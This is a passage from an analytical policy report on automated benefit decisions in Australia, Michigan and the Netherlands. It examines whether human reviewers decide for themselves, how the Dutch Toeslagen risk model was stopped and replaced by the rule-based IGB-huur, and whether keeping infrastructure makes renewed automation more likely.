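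Australia could close the gap while keeping section 6A. Parliament could require the Secretary to list each type of decision made by a program in a legislative instrument, which either house can strike down. To restart a program, Services Australia would have to add the decision to the list and wait until the period for parliament to object had ended. Officials could continue automating routine payments, and parliament would have a chance to stop another Robodebt before any letters went out.

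## Whether the people who took over the decisions decide for themselves

An official's approval may satisfy a ban on decisions made "solely" by a computer without changing who decides. The official has decision authority only if she can reach a different answer from the computer's and sometimes does.

In its guidance, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects a reviewer to have real authority, understand the basis of the automated output and be able to override it, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. In draft guidelines, the Dutch data protection regulator wanted reviewers to use that authority when necessary, and warned that someone with formal permission to overrule an algorithm "may encounter obstacles in practice", as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reported. The final guidelines came out in July 2025.

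An auditor can't observe understanding or authority directly, but can look for signs of them in an agency's records.

| Sign | What to measure | What suggests a mere signature |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Minutes between opening a file and approving the finding | Less time than it takes to read the file |
| Access to evidence | Which documents the official opened | Only the flag and the proposed amount |
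| Freedom to disagree | The steps needed to reject a flag and to approve one | Rejecting takes a manager's consent and approving takes a click |
| Share of flags overturned | Rejections, by official and by type of flag | Almost none, although appeals keep exposing errors |
| Unanswered letters | How cases end when nobody replies | Nearly all end against the claimant |

None of these signs is enough on its own. An official might properly reject Anna's flag in two minutes because her last payslip is on file. Another might spend an hour on it with only the quarterly total of 6,500 and still not know which weeks she earned it in.

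### What Michigan's re-examination measured

The best-known figure about MiDAS, its 93 percent error rate, comes from the first part of Michigan's review of old fraud findings. That part found 20,965 wrong findings among 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases and that the state had checked only some of them.

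In May 2017 the Associated Press (2017) compared this figure with a reversal rate of about 44 percent for cases with some staff involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's own count at the time was slightly higher, at 47.5 percent, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

| Stage of the review | Decided by software alone | Some staff involvement |
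|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20,965 of 22,427 reversed (93%) | Not yet reviewed |
| Early May 2017 | No new figure | 6,872 of 14,454 reversed (47.5%) |
| August 2017, final | 85% of 40,195 reversed | 44% of 22,589 reversed |

If the reversals from 2016 all stood, the agency must have reversed about 74 percent of the software's other findings, so the first batch was worse than the rest. The groups also changed size. In May the agency had said that roughly 28,000 cases involved staff. That number later dropped, perhaps partly because the final totals left out 4,955 cases that people had already resolved through appeals.

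The gap between the final rates of 85 and 44 percent doesn't show how much the investigators contributed, because the program chose which cases to refer to them. Suppose it raised 500 flags based on weekly wage records, 40 percent of them wrong, and 500 based on spread wages, 90 percent of them wrong. If it referred only the first group, and the investigators approved every flag without reading it, a later review would still reverse 40 percent of the investigators' findings and 90 percent of those the program made alone.

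The figures could also make the investigators look worse than they were. The review covered only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out every flag an investigator had rejected. An investigator who rejected 900 bad flags and approved 100 others, 44 of them wrongly, would have the same reversal rate as one who received only 100 flags and approved them all, 44 of them wrongly.

Of the findings with staff involvement that the agency had reversed by May 2017, 72 percent had rested on wages averaged over a quarter. These almost 5,000 cases made up about a third of all those the agency had reviewed in this group, and the false inference had gone uncorrected even though a person had taken some part in each case. In another 15 percent of the reversals, the reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new, which the original staff might also have learned if they had reached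 the claimant.

A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant had been right. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said in August that most reversals involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The 93 percent therefore measures unsupported fraud findings, and the share of people who owed nothing was probably lower.

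Michigan would have to assign cases at random to isolate the effect of review. It can't lawfully let software make some of the fraud findings for comparison, but it could show half its investigators the software's flag and proposed amount and give the other half only the documents. If the first group found fraud much more often in similar cases, the flag and proposed amount would be influencing them.

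Staff can also take over one part of a decision and leave another to the software. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that state auditors later found the agency had miscalculated or failed to impose penalties in 84 percent of 25 sampled cases. The auditors said the agency had not programmed its fraud software correctly. The penalties were often too low, so the errors mostly helped claimants. But they suggest that the employees who now made the fraud findings were not reliably checking the resulting penalty amounts.

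### How Dutch officials treated the cases the model picked

Dutch officials formally had more independence. The risk model selected applications for them to examine but did not propose decisions, and they were not told its scores. Officials reduced or stopped the allowance in 60 to 70 percent of the nearly 93,000 applications the model selected. They left the allowance unchanged or raised it in the rest, so selection alone did not determine the outcome.

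*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (December 2024) compared these cases with other checks and found no evidence that officials had been harsher with people the model had picked. Toeslagen employees who had never handled the model's cases went through 2,400 files. Half came from the model, split equally between rent and childcare benefit. The other half came from checks on people with large childcare allowances and on rent applicants whom an official had earlier marked for manual handling. The employees recorded each step their colleagues had taken, such as a letter or a phone call, without judging whether the decision was right. Two outside professors supervised the work.

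Where the groups differed, cases in the model group often fared better. Officials phoned the applicant or a third party, such as a childcare provider, in 140 of the 1,200 cases in the model group and 83 of the 1,200 in the comparison group. Within a year, Toeslagen entered 28 people from the model group in the fraud register, compared with 34 from the comparison group.

The largest difference was in the opposite direction and concerned the "deviating treatment" label, which sent every later application or change from the labelled person to an official. In childcare cases, officials added the label after 233 of the 600 checks that came from the model and 186 of the 600 others. A single selection by the model could therefore result in lasting review by officials, though the label seldom led them to ask for more evidence. Toeslagen has since deleted labels more than a year old and tightened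 the rules for adding them.

Officials had stopped the allowance in 200 of the sampled model cases. They had sent letters asking for information in 185 of these, and in 170 they got no reply or an incomplete one. The law then required them to send a reminder and wait for its deadline to pass before stopping the money, but they sent only 15 reminders. Reminders were just as rare in the stopped childcare cases that came from the other check, so the model was not the cause. Officials treated silence much as MiDAS did, although they stopped an allowance rather than making a fraud finding.

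The study has several weaknesses. The rent comparison failed because officials had usually checked those applicants shortly before, so they wrote to only 12 of the 600, compared with 423 of 600 in the model group. The researchers also drew equal numbers of files for each outcome, so percentages from the sample don't describe all 93,000 applications. The supervising professors warned that officials might have been unnecessarily harsh with *every* group, and advised Toeslagen to define harshness and find ways to monitor it.

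Both comparison groups also consisted of people whom Toeslagen already considered high-risk. The study can therefore show that officials treated the two groups alike, but not whether they would have been more lenient with a randomly chosen applicant. Mixing some randomly chosen applications into the officials' queue, without telling them which ones, would have answered that question.

### Experiments on officials and algorithmic advice

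Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to ignore good advice because it comes from a machine. Recent studies have found both, and those that observed public officials at work found less blind obedience than the history of MiDAS might suggest.

The closest match to Michigan's case comes from Colorado. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, gave eight of the state's unemployment adjudicators a language model that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. They worked through old claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. The adjudicators used the draft unedited only 22 percent of the time and almost never discarded it. Quality reviewers, who didn't know how each version had been produced, preferred the edited drafts to the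 model's own. The researchers found no evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance. However, accepting a mediocre question does far less damage than accepting a false accusation. The agency also chose the participants, and they had no backlog to clear during the trial.

A much larger trial tested a tool that, like the Dutch model, helped choose whom to investigate. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 cases in which teams of American child protection workers decided whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. For a random share of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care. The teams looked at the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available, but they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Hospital admissions for injuries still fell by 21 percent among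 the children whose teams had access to the score. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to other relevant facts, such as recent changes in the family.

Interviews with frontline officials support the same conclusion. Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* found that officials most often combined algorithmic tools with their own judgement, sometimes ignored the tools and rarely deferred to them. This is weaker evidence than the trials because people may not notice or admit when they defer.

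The most worrying result comes from caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food aid but don't decide their claims. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 of them 45 difficult questions about the rules, most with a chatbot's suggested answer, and controlled how many suggestions were wrong. On the easier questions, a wrong suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy by about two-thirds. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy. They also ignored good advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got about a third wrong.

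Training may help people avoid following incorrect advice, but it may not stop them from rejecting correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed incorrect advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

These results are compatible if the most important factor is whether people can check the advice. The child protection teams knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account. Many of the caseworkers had no evidence to check a confident wrong answer against, and neither did a Michigan examiner looking at a quarterly total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An agency that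 wants independent decisions should therefore prioritize giving officials separate evidence over warning them not to trust the software.

### How authority drifts back to the software

Officials can also lose their independence gradually, without anyone ordering it. Suppose ten officials each have 30 hours a week to review flags, and 600 flags arrive each week, which leaves 30 minutes per flag. If four officials leave and the flags rise to 900 a week, the remaining six have 12 minutes per flag. If it takes 20 minutes to reach an employer and get weekly wages, they can no longer do this for every flag. The rules still require an official's decision, but the officials can only keep up by approving the proposed findings.

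People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they are under mental strain, according to research in aviation, medicine and the military summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). One of the Colorado adjudicators expected the drafting tool to be most useful "during times of a backlog", when adjudicators would also have the least time to correct its drafts.

It is less certain that familiarity alone makes people more compliant. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes a model in which judges are assumed to respond more to recommendations when they receive them in more of their cases. Gosciak and colleagues found that agreement with the chatbot stayed stable over the 45 questions. One short test can't rule out a change over several years, and Magesh and colleagues say agencies would need to monitor their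 staff's reliance continuously.

An agency may not know that drift has happened. In 2025 the Dutch tax administration told the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it used more than 100 selection tools. The regulator concluded from its answers that some of them involved no human intervention, or that the administration didn't know whether they did. The law doesn't require human intervention where a selection has no significant effect on anyone, so this may be harmless in some cases. But the finance ministry acknowledged in *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025) that the administration could not show that it met the requirements. The ICO (2026) cites evidence that British organisations also apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

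The share of flags that officials reject can be a misleading measure of whether they check them. Suppose 40 of every 100 flags are wrong and a proper check catches nine out of ten errors. Officials who check every flag will reject 36. If they have time to check only a random quarter and approve the rest unread, they will reject nine. They would also reject nine if they checked every flag but better software had reduced the number of wrong ones to ten. The rejection rate is the same in both cases, but 34 percent of the approved flags would be wrong in the first and about 1 percent in the second.

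A second check can tell the two apart. Each month, experienced officials who can't see the first decision would re-examine the evidence for a random sample of approved findings. The agency could also add test cases with known errors and count how many its staff catch. Time per case would give an earlier warning than appeals, because it falls as soon as the workload grows. Appeals take months to reveal mistakes and miss those that people don't contest.

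Monitoring helps only if the agency acts on it, and an agency short of staff will find it hard to slow down. Limiting the number of flags in advance, as the Dutch office did each month, is safer because a staff shortage then leads to fewer checks rather than quicker ones. Michigan could set a minimum review time for each type of case and have its platform hold back new flags once investigators' hours are full. It would also have to keep paying people who are still claiming benefits while their flags wait for review, because otherwise the delay itself would penalize them.

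## The Dutch benefits risk model, stopped in 2020 and succeeded in 2025

Officials can judge only the cases that reach them. At Toeslagen, a statistical model chose many of those cases from April 2013 to November 2019. Since June 2025, a much simpler set of rules called IGB-huur has chosen some of them, for rent benefit only. This is a case of renewed delegation, because the office withdrew selection authority from one piece of software and gave it to another about five and a half years later. The new tool works very differently, however, and took far longer to introduce.

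### How the old model chose cases

Toeslagen decides on allowances once a month. Before each payment, its platform TVS drafts a decision for each household from the latest income, rent, childcare hours and other details, and compares the new total for the year with the previous one. The Dutch finance ministry told parliament that Toeslagen loaded all the drafts for rent and childcare benefit and added other data, such as the number of people registered at a parent's address (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). The model then scored each application from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2.

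Each month, the office sent its supervision staff as many of the highest-scoring cases as they had time for. Even a very high score did not always lead to a check. In a second letter, the Ministerie van Financiën (2021) explained that the office skipped applications in which nothing had changed, those it had recently checked and those already under objection. An applicant's chance of selection therefore depended on her own details, other people's scores and how many officials were free.

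If the model selected someone, they did not receive any increase in their allowance until an official had finished the check. For example, a tenant who received €200 a month and reported a rent increase that would raise her allowance to €250 would keep receiving €200 during the check. A new applicant received nothing in the meantime.

The officials did not know an application's score or why it had been selected. This kept the model from swaying their judgement, but it also meant they could not ask directly about the suspicious detail. They checked the application against the legal conditions and asked either for a few documents or for complete proof over a longer period.

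Toeslagen wanted to catch errors before they grew into large debts. But until October 2019 it applied the law so strictly that a parent who had left a small part of the childcare bill unpaid could lose the whole allowance. If two parents had made this mistake and the model picked only one, she could end up with a large debt while the other kept the money.

### What the model learned from

Toeslagen's staff built the model in 2013 from applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. They proposed indicators, such as income, outstanding debts or the distance between home and nursery, and the model calculated how well each one distinguished correct applications from incorrect ones. If errors were more common among parents who lived over 10 kilometres from the nursery, for instance, the model set a threshold at that distance and raised the scores of parents beyond it. An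 indicator could also lower a score.

The model's weights changed as the office added new examples, and the indicators affected one another. For example, two people registered at one address might be a single parent and a child, or two adults with no child, which is unusual in a claim for childcare benefit. The model therefore combined the number of residents with the number of children. Because of such combinations, the ministry could not work out how much any single indicator had added to a score.

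The model found correlations between indicators and errors, but nobody established beforehand why they occurred together. The official *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* reports that 42 percent of the rent benefit applicants selected by the model had entered a rent divisible by ten, compared with 6 percent of all recipients. Applicants may enter a round figure because they are guessing or because it is their actual rent.

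A more serious weakness was that the examples recorded officials' conclusions, which were sometimes wrong. If an applicant did not send documents, or Toeslagen failed to record them properly, an official could wrongly cut the allowance. The application would then presumably have counted as incorrect when the model next learned from past cases.

The examples also over-represented people whom the office already distrusted. Some of the first examples came from the predecessor of the FSV fraud register. Later examples included checks on people on the office's supervision list, whose applications all went to an official. The office added some randomly chosen applications over the years, which should have reduced this bias but not removed it.

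One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and dual nationals counted as Dutch if either nationality was Dutch. The office included it partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because staff had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. After hearing the office's explanation, he replied that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The indicator became less useful as the model received more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, and by the spring of 2019 staff had removed it from both versions. The data protection authority later judged its use unlawful and discriminatory because the office could have used less intrusive means.

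Removing the indicator seems to have made little difference to who scored highest. From 2015 to 2019, 21 percent of the childcare applicants whom officials checked after selection did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4 percent of all recipients. In one month of 2019, after staff had removed the indicator from the childcare model, 21 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring applicants did not have Dutch nationality. The comparison is rough because officials did not check everyone with a high score.

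Other indicators probably carried similar information. The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, the Dutch personal identifier, to estimate how long they had been in the country. The median was 2 years among selected childcare applicants and 28 years among all recipients. An agency that drops a discriminatory variable should therefore check whether its selections change.

Toeslagen evaluated the model's technical performance, the checks and the money they brought in, but it did not properly examine whom the model was selecting until an advisory committee asked at the end of 2019. By then the model had run for more than six years, and officials had checked about 79,000 people it had selected since 2014.

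### One halt to free staff, another on legal grounds

The halt of November 2019 was a staffing decision that freed officials to handle objections and complaints. The office could have resumed the monthly selection as soon as it had enough people again.

Management stopped the model permanently in July 2020 because the office had not adequately described the privacy risks, or what it was doing about them, in a data protection impact assessment, as the GDPR requires. An office can fix that problem by writing a better assessment. Discrimination was not the stated reason, although the data protection authority published its findings on nationality in the same month.

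Toeslagen did write one, and management adopted it in March 2021, eight months after the formal stop. The Ministerie van Financiën (2022) told parliament that in December 2020 the office had not yet decided to give up the model permanently.

### The repayment model disclosed in 2022

In November 2021 the state secretary told parliament that Toeslagen was not using any self-learning models. Three months later her successor admitted that this answer had wrongly left one out. The office had been developing this model since 2018 to predict which parents with childcare benefit would have trouble repaying money six months later. It launched the model in mid-2020 but suspended it soon after because of the privacy problems with the benefits risk model. It restarted the model in February 2021 after writing an additional privacy assessment.

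The repayment model uses eight indicators, including the number of children in childcare, outstanding benefit debts and the gap between a family's provisional and final allowance. Nationality is not one of them. Staff offer personal guidance to the parents with the highest scores, who can refuse it or stop at any time. A high score does not change the allowance or lead to an extra check, so the model has no selection authority as long as the office uses it only to offer help. But the office could also use a list of parents likely to fall into debt for stricter purposes, and it had already let the old risk scores spread to such uses.

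The repayment model is a small but direct example of latent capacity, because staff trained it on the risk model's prepared data, though not on the old weights or case examples. They planned to give it separate code when they retrained it at the end of 2022.

Until January 2022, the same prepared data also fed a procedure called "high allowance, high risk", which sends large childcare claims to officials before payment. So software still selected some claims at Toeslagen after 2020. The ministry knew of no other models with risk scores or indicators, but it could not rule out that more existed and began an inventory.

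### A successor with fixed rules

In 2020 management also concluded that the risk model was poor at tailoring the office's response to each person. It wanted a successor that could lead to a phone call, a reminder letter or personal guidance as well as a correction, so it called the new model the treatment-choice model. The version for rent benefit later became IGB-huur, short for *Indicatiegericht Behandelen voor de Huurtoeslag*, or indication-based handling of rent benefit.

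The designers replaced the score with fixed rules. The office could select an application for a check if it met at least one of them. An early example of a rule was that the rent had changed three times in quick succession, which might mean the tenant did not know which amount to enter. The official would know why the tool had picked the case and would tell the applicant.

The designers took the rules from the legal conditions for rent benefit and from conversations with officials, who drew partly on past experience. The office had decided not to reuse its old case examples, but some of what its staff had learned from such cases still entered the new tool. This is hard to avoid, and it is probably less risky than reusing the data because people can question a written rule. But nobody tested the rules statistically before the second pilot.

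In the first pilot, officials handled 150 applications between April and December 2021. In November 2021, the state secretary told parliament that the pilot would cover 500. Civil servants corrected the figure in May 2024 in an internal note to a later state secretary. The note appears in Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzenden Kamerbrief IGB-Huur* (2025).

Applicants and officials both liked knowing the reason for a check, and applicants appreciated the phone calls, but the calls took time. Because the office kept paying during the check, a person who was receiving €100 a month too much would owe another €300 after a three-month check. Under the old model, the office had avoided this by holding back new money, which hurt people who had made no mistake. The civil servants thought the rules worked better than random selection, though 150 cases were too few to show it.

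### Why the office wanted to select cases again

According to the same notes, random samples were Toeslagen's only way in May 2024 of checking rent benefit at the advance stage, before it fixed the final amount. The civil servants argued that Toeslagen had a duty to ensure that it awarded every type of allowance lawfully, and that stopping the risk model had left a gap that IGB-huur should fill from 2025.

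This gap began when the model went idle, eight months before the legal stop of July 2020, though the civil servants dated it from the stop. The legal stop made the gap lasting. The office also had separate checks on applicants' income and assets.

Random checks can meet a duty to supervise, but they take more work to find the same number of errors. Suppose 10 percent of all rent benefit advances are wrong, and a good rule picks out a group in which 30 percent are wrong. To find 300 errors, officials would have to check 3,000 people at random or 1,000 people picked by the rule. Random checks would bother 2,700 people who had made no mistake, compared with 700 under the rule. But random checks spread the burden equally, while the rule puts all of it on people who happen to meet it.

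Parliament had also become less wary of such tools. By May 2024 it had adopted a motion by members Martens-America and Van Zanten asking the government not to rule out risk-based checks in advance. The motion did not oblige Toeslagen to adopt IGB-huur, but it made a return to selection politically easier.

### The second pilot

The civil servants gave the state secretary three options for a larger test. The office could carry out the whole process, including stopping payments and reclaiming money. It could select and check cases without changing anyone's allowance, but then it would demand documents for no purpose and knowingly leave wrong amounts in place. Or it could only select cases, which would show who was selected under the rules but not whether those selections were correct.

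The civil servants asked for approval of the full process, with an evaluation halfway through. This was the most realistic test and the riskiest for the people in it, who might have to repay money because of a rule that later turned out to discriminate. The civil servants acknowledged that this would be hard to reconcile with the ban on indirect discrimination.

The pilot covered 2,400 cases in seven monthly rounds. The office used nine indicators to select about 1,600 of them and drew the other 800 at random.

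| Indicator | Why it might point to an error | Result in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant owns the home | Owners have no right to rent benefit | Adopted |
| Someone related to the applicant lives at the address but is missing from the application | The household may be larger than stated | Adopted |
| The rent differs greatly from earlier in the year | One of the amounts may be wrong | Analysis unfinished |
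| The rent differs greatly from the landlord's figure | The tenant's figure may be wrong | Analysis unfinished |
| The applicant needed several attempts to enter the rent | The applicant may be unsure, or trying out amounts | Not adopted |
| The rent was briefly below the legal limit, then above it | The applicant may have entered a low rent first to gain a lasting right | Not adopted |
| The rent was above the limit, then below it | The applicant may have changed it to qualify, or corrected a mistake | Not adopted |
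| The rent is at or just under the limit | The applicant may have mistaken the limit for the amount to enter | Not adopted |
| The service charges look unusual | Many people misunderstand these charges | Not adopted |

None of the indicators refers to nationality, but people without Dutch nationality made up 24 percent of those selected in the first three rounds of the pilot, compared with 14 percent of all rent benefit recipients. They were about 1.7 times as common among those selected as among recipients. Under the old model they were more than four times as common, making up 31 percent of the rent applicants checked and 7 percent of all recipients. Young people, single people without children and people with high rents for their income were also over-represented in the pilot.

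Over-representation does not by itself show that the rules are unfair. Suppose 24 of every 100 people selected for a check do not have Dutch nationality. If officials find errors in 12 of these 24 cases and in 38 of the other 76, the rules are right half the time for both groups. If they find errors in only 6 of the 24, the rules select people without Dutch nationality on weaker grounds.

The random cases help show how often the rules miss errors in each group, but 800 is a small sample for this. About 112 of them would belong to people without Dutch nationality. If one in ten of those contained an error, the office would have only 11 errors to judge by, and far fewer for each indicator.

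Toeslagen's directors continued the pilot but postponed the final award for all 2,400 people so that they could still undo corrections if a rule proved discriminatory. They also had staff monitor the remaining rounds and evaluate each indicator separately. Postponing the award was a sensible safeguard, although a person whose monthly payment had stopped would still have had to manage without it in the meantime.

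### Two criteria and a start date

By May 2025 the evaluation was almost finished. Two of the nine indicators, home ownership and a related person missing from the application, had led to corrections more often than random selection. The civil servants reported that neither produced disproportionate representation, but their note included no nationality figures for either. They said two others, based on rent differences, might be added later. For the remaining five, they either could not establish that the indicator worked or expected changes to rent benefit in 2026 to make it pointless.

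The office had also assessed the tool's effect on human rights with experts from Utrecht University, who found no high risks. In 2024 the civil servants had planned to complete a full data protection impact assessment, but a year later they relied on a lighter privacy risk analysis, which they had written before the second pilot and then updated. An adviser whose name the ministry blacked out agreed that the risk was low, on condition that the office continue its broader privacy assessments.

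The civil servants also wrote that the selection criteria involved no personal data. This is hard to accept, because whether someone owns a home and whom they live with are facts about that person. The civil servants were more accurate in 2024, when they wrote only that the rules did not use personal *characteristics*. The distinction matters because the office had to stop its last model over an inadequate privacy assessment.

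State secretary Palmen (2025) told parliament on 19 May 2025 that the office would start using IGB-huur on 1 June. This kept a 2021 promise to inform parliament before the successor went into regular use, though it gave members less than two weeks to react. In a short letter, Palmen wrote that the criteria prevented unfair or unexplained over-selection of any group. The letter omitted the interim nationality figures, but the ministry published the internal notes containing them.

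### What has happened since June 2025

The office has published very little about how well IGB-huur works. In its annual report for 2025, Dienst Toeslagen confirmed that it had introduced the tool mid-year and expanded its checks on rent benefit, but did not report how many people the tool had selected or how many of their allowances were wrong. In July 2026 the Ministerie van Financiën (2026) sent parliament its half-yearly update but did not mention IGB-huur in the section on enforcement. More than a year after the tool was introduced, outsiders still can't tell whether it performs as well as it did in the pilot.

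Dienst Toeslagen also missed its target for lawful payments in 2025, mainly because of rent benefit. The miss is weak evidence about IGB-huur, because the model ran for only part of the year and a change in the budget rules had lowered the permitted error from about 4 to about 3 percent. The biggest uncertainty was in private renting, where the office lacks the information to check who is entitled to the benefit. According to Dienst Toeslagen's *Stand van de uitvoering 2026* (2026), it receives almost no data from private landlords, and the public registers of homes and residents contain errors. A rule about who lives at an address can therefore flag an honest tenant when a register is wrong, so the official has to check the register as well as the tenant.

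In 2020 the office also halted its "intensive supervision", the investigation of serious abuse that can end in a fine or prosecution. Parliament asked for a quick restart in a motion by the member Van Eijk, and the Ministerie van Financiën (2025) reported that the process for individual suspicions was fully running again from 15 December 2025. Officials decide on the fines, so the restart did not give authority back to software, but it shows how much the political mood had changed since the scandal.

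The office has gone further in changing people's allowances without their request. In 2025 it adjusted those of more than 50,000 people, using data on income and childcare costs. For changes based on childcare data in 2026, parents get a letter and have three weeks to stop the change before it takes effect. If they do nothing, the household's advance goes down. In just over 100 cases from 2024 where the office could isolate the effect, its figure matched the final one. It is unclear whether an official reviews each change. If none does, the software has decision authority, and the practice is more consequential than IGB-huur for a parent who misses the letter.

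Dienst Toeslagen's own vision on algorithmic systems requires human rights assessments and bias tests for high-impact systems, and bans complex self-learning systems as a basis for decisions with legal effects. The ban might not have stopped the old risk model, because officials made the final decisions and the model only selected cases for them to review.

### Renewed delegation or a narrower tool

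| | Old risk model | IGB-huur |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Rent and childcare | Rent |
| Timing | Monthly, before the formal decision | The same, according to the 2021 design |
| Data | Application details and other records | Application details and records on homes and households |
| Staff | Toeslagen's officials | Toeslagen's officials, who also helped to devise the rules |
| Reason for selection | A high score from many weighted indicators | Meeting either of two fixed criteria |
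| Learning from past cases | Repeated | None, and no reuse of the old examples |
| What the official knows | Neither the score nor the reason | The reason, which the applicant also hears |
| Money during the check | New payments and increases waited | Payments continued in the first pilot |

The first four rows support the view that what remained made it easy to delegate again. TVS still produced a draft decision every month, so the designers already had a point at which to select cases. The office still held the application data and employed people who knew how to check it. It began work on the successor in the year it formally stopped the old model, and never had to rebuild the surrounding process.

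The other rows support the view that IGB-huur is a lawful and much narrower tool for a duty that never lapsed. Both criteria concern legal conditions for rent benefit. A homeowner has no right to the benefit for that home. The people the old model picked typically had low incomes, which is a reason to receive the benefit. An applicant can also understand and dispute a claim that she owns her home, which she could hardly do with a score of 0.8. The office has promised to keep drawing random cases alongside the selected ones, so it can notice if a criterion stops working.

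Both views are partly right, but "easy" is an exaggeration. Toeslagen had little experience with such models when it developed the old one and put it into use in 2013. The successor took about five years, even though the platform, data and staff were in place. Most of that time evidently went into deciding what the tool should be allowed to do and testing whether it was fair. Keeping the infrastructure made the return cheaper than starting over, but the new safeguards slowed it and made the tool smaller.

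The tool may soon change again. One of its criteria concerns related people at the same address, and Palmen gave blended families as an example. Under current law, they can count as benefit partners even if they only share a home or one cares for the other. A bill would abolish that rule on 1 January 2027, and Dienst Toeslagen supports the change because the rule often treats people as partners when they are not. The office would then have to narrow or drop the criterion, and it could also add the two indicators on rent differences that it set aside in 2025. It should publish the error rates and nationality shares for each criterion before it adds any, because the 2021 promise covered only the tool's first regular use.

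## Whether keeping the infrastructure makes renewed automation more likely

The Dutch office built its new selection tool around a platform, data and staff it had kept, but it might have returned to selection without them. A fair test would compare agencies that kept their infrastructure with those that dismantled it, but very few have dismantled much. The case for a link therefore rests partly on an argument about costs and partly on what happened after other governments withdrew software.

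### The argument from latent capacity

The argument has three premises:

1. An agency that keeps its platform, data and suppliers can restart automated decisions for less than it would cost to build a new system.
2. The pressures that led it to automate, such as tight budgets and backlogs, continue after the reversal.
3. Courts, journalists and politicians gradually lose interest, so a restart becomes less risky for the agency.

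There is good evidence that keeping the infrastructure makes automation cheaper to restart. Dutch staff trained the repayment model on data they had already prepared for the risk model. Financial pressure also persisted in Australia, where the government was counting on savings from automated income reporting soon after it promised to refund debts calculated by income averaging.

The claim that attention fades is less certain. The Dutch parliament became more open to risk-based checks within four years of the shutdown, but Australian critics still cited Robodebt in 2026 to oppose new powers to automate. A scandal with a memorable name may make restarting automation risky for a decade or more.

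Even if all three premises are true, they don't quite show that keeping the infrastructure makes renewed automation more likely. A cheaper restart changes what an agency does only if cost was the obstacle. Some agencies would not restart however little it cost, because the law forbids it, and others are under so much pressure to automate that they would buy a whole new system.

### Hysteresis, or why stopping does not undo starting

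Hysteresis occurs when a system does not return to its earlier state after the cause of a change is gone. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, found it in a model of a firm that pays one cost to enter a market and another to leave, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. The firm enters only when the price exceeds its running costs plus the interest on the entry cost, and leaves only when the price falls below its running costs minus the interest on the exit cost.

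Suppose running costs are 100 a year, entering costs 200, leaving costs 100 and the interest rate is 5 percent. A firm enters only if the price rises above 110, and leaves only if it falls below 95. At a price of 105, a firm already in the market stays in and a firm outside stays out. If the price rises enough to draw the outside firm in and then falls back to 105, that firm stays in too.

The gap between the two prices is wider than these sums suggest, because a firm that can't predict the price has a reason to wait before paying either cost. Dixit found that hysteresis was significant even when the one-off costs were small. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, which extends the analysis to other kinds of uncertainty, shows that the gap tends to widen as those costs grow.

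For a benefit agency, the expected yearly savings from automation correspond to the price. An agency that has already paid for a system may keep running it even if the savings would have been too small to justify buying it. After a complete dismantling, the same effect protects claimants, because moderate savings would not justify paying the entry cost again.

A partial reversal gives up much of this protection. Dixit's firm pays the full entry cost each time it returns, but an agency that keeps its platform can return for less, like a firm that closes a factory and maintains the machines. The agency also differs from a firm in that false accusations cost claimants money but do not reduce the agency's expected savings unless a court or legislature makes it pay.

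### When an agency would restart

In a simple model that includes that legal risk, an agency restarts automation if its expected gain exceeds the cost of restarting plus the expected legal and political damage. The gain is 40 in invented units, and restarting costs 5 if the agency kept its infrastructure and 50 if it dismantled it.

| Situation | Cost of restarting | The agency restarts if the legal and political cost is |
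|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure kept | 5 | Below 35 |
| Infrastructure dismantled | 50 | It never restarts |
| Dismantled, but AI coding tools cut rebuilding to 10 | 10 | Below 30 |
| Dismantled, and the tools cut only the programming | 32 | Below 8 |

With the original figures, dismantling the infrastructure prevents renewed automation, because rebuilding would cost more than the agency would gain. This holds only while the gain stays at 40. If a recession doubled the gain to 80, the agency would rebuild whenever the legal and political cost was below 30.

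If rebuilding costs only 10, dismantling the infrastructure changes the outcome only when the legal and political cost is between 30 and 35. A law that raised this cost to 36 would stop the agency from automating again whether or not it had kept the infrastructure.

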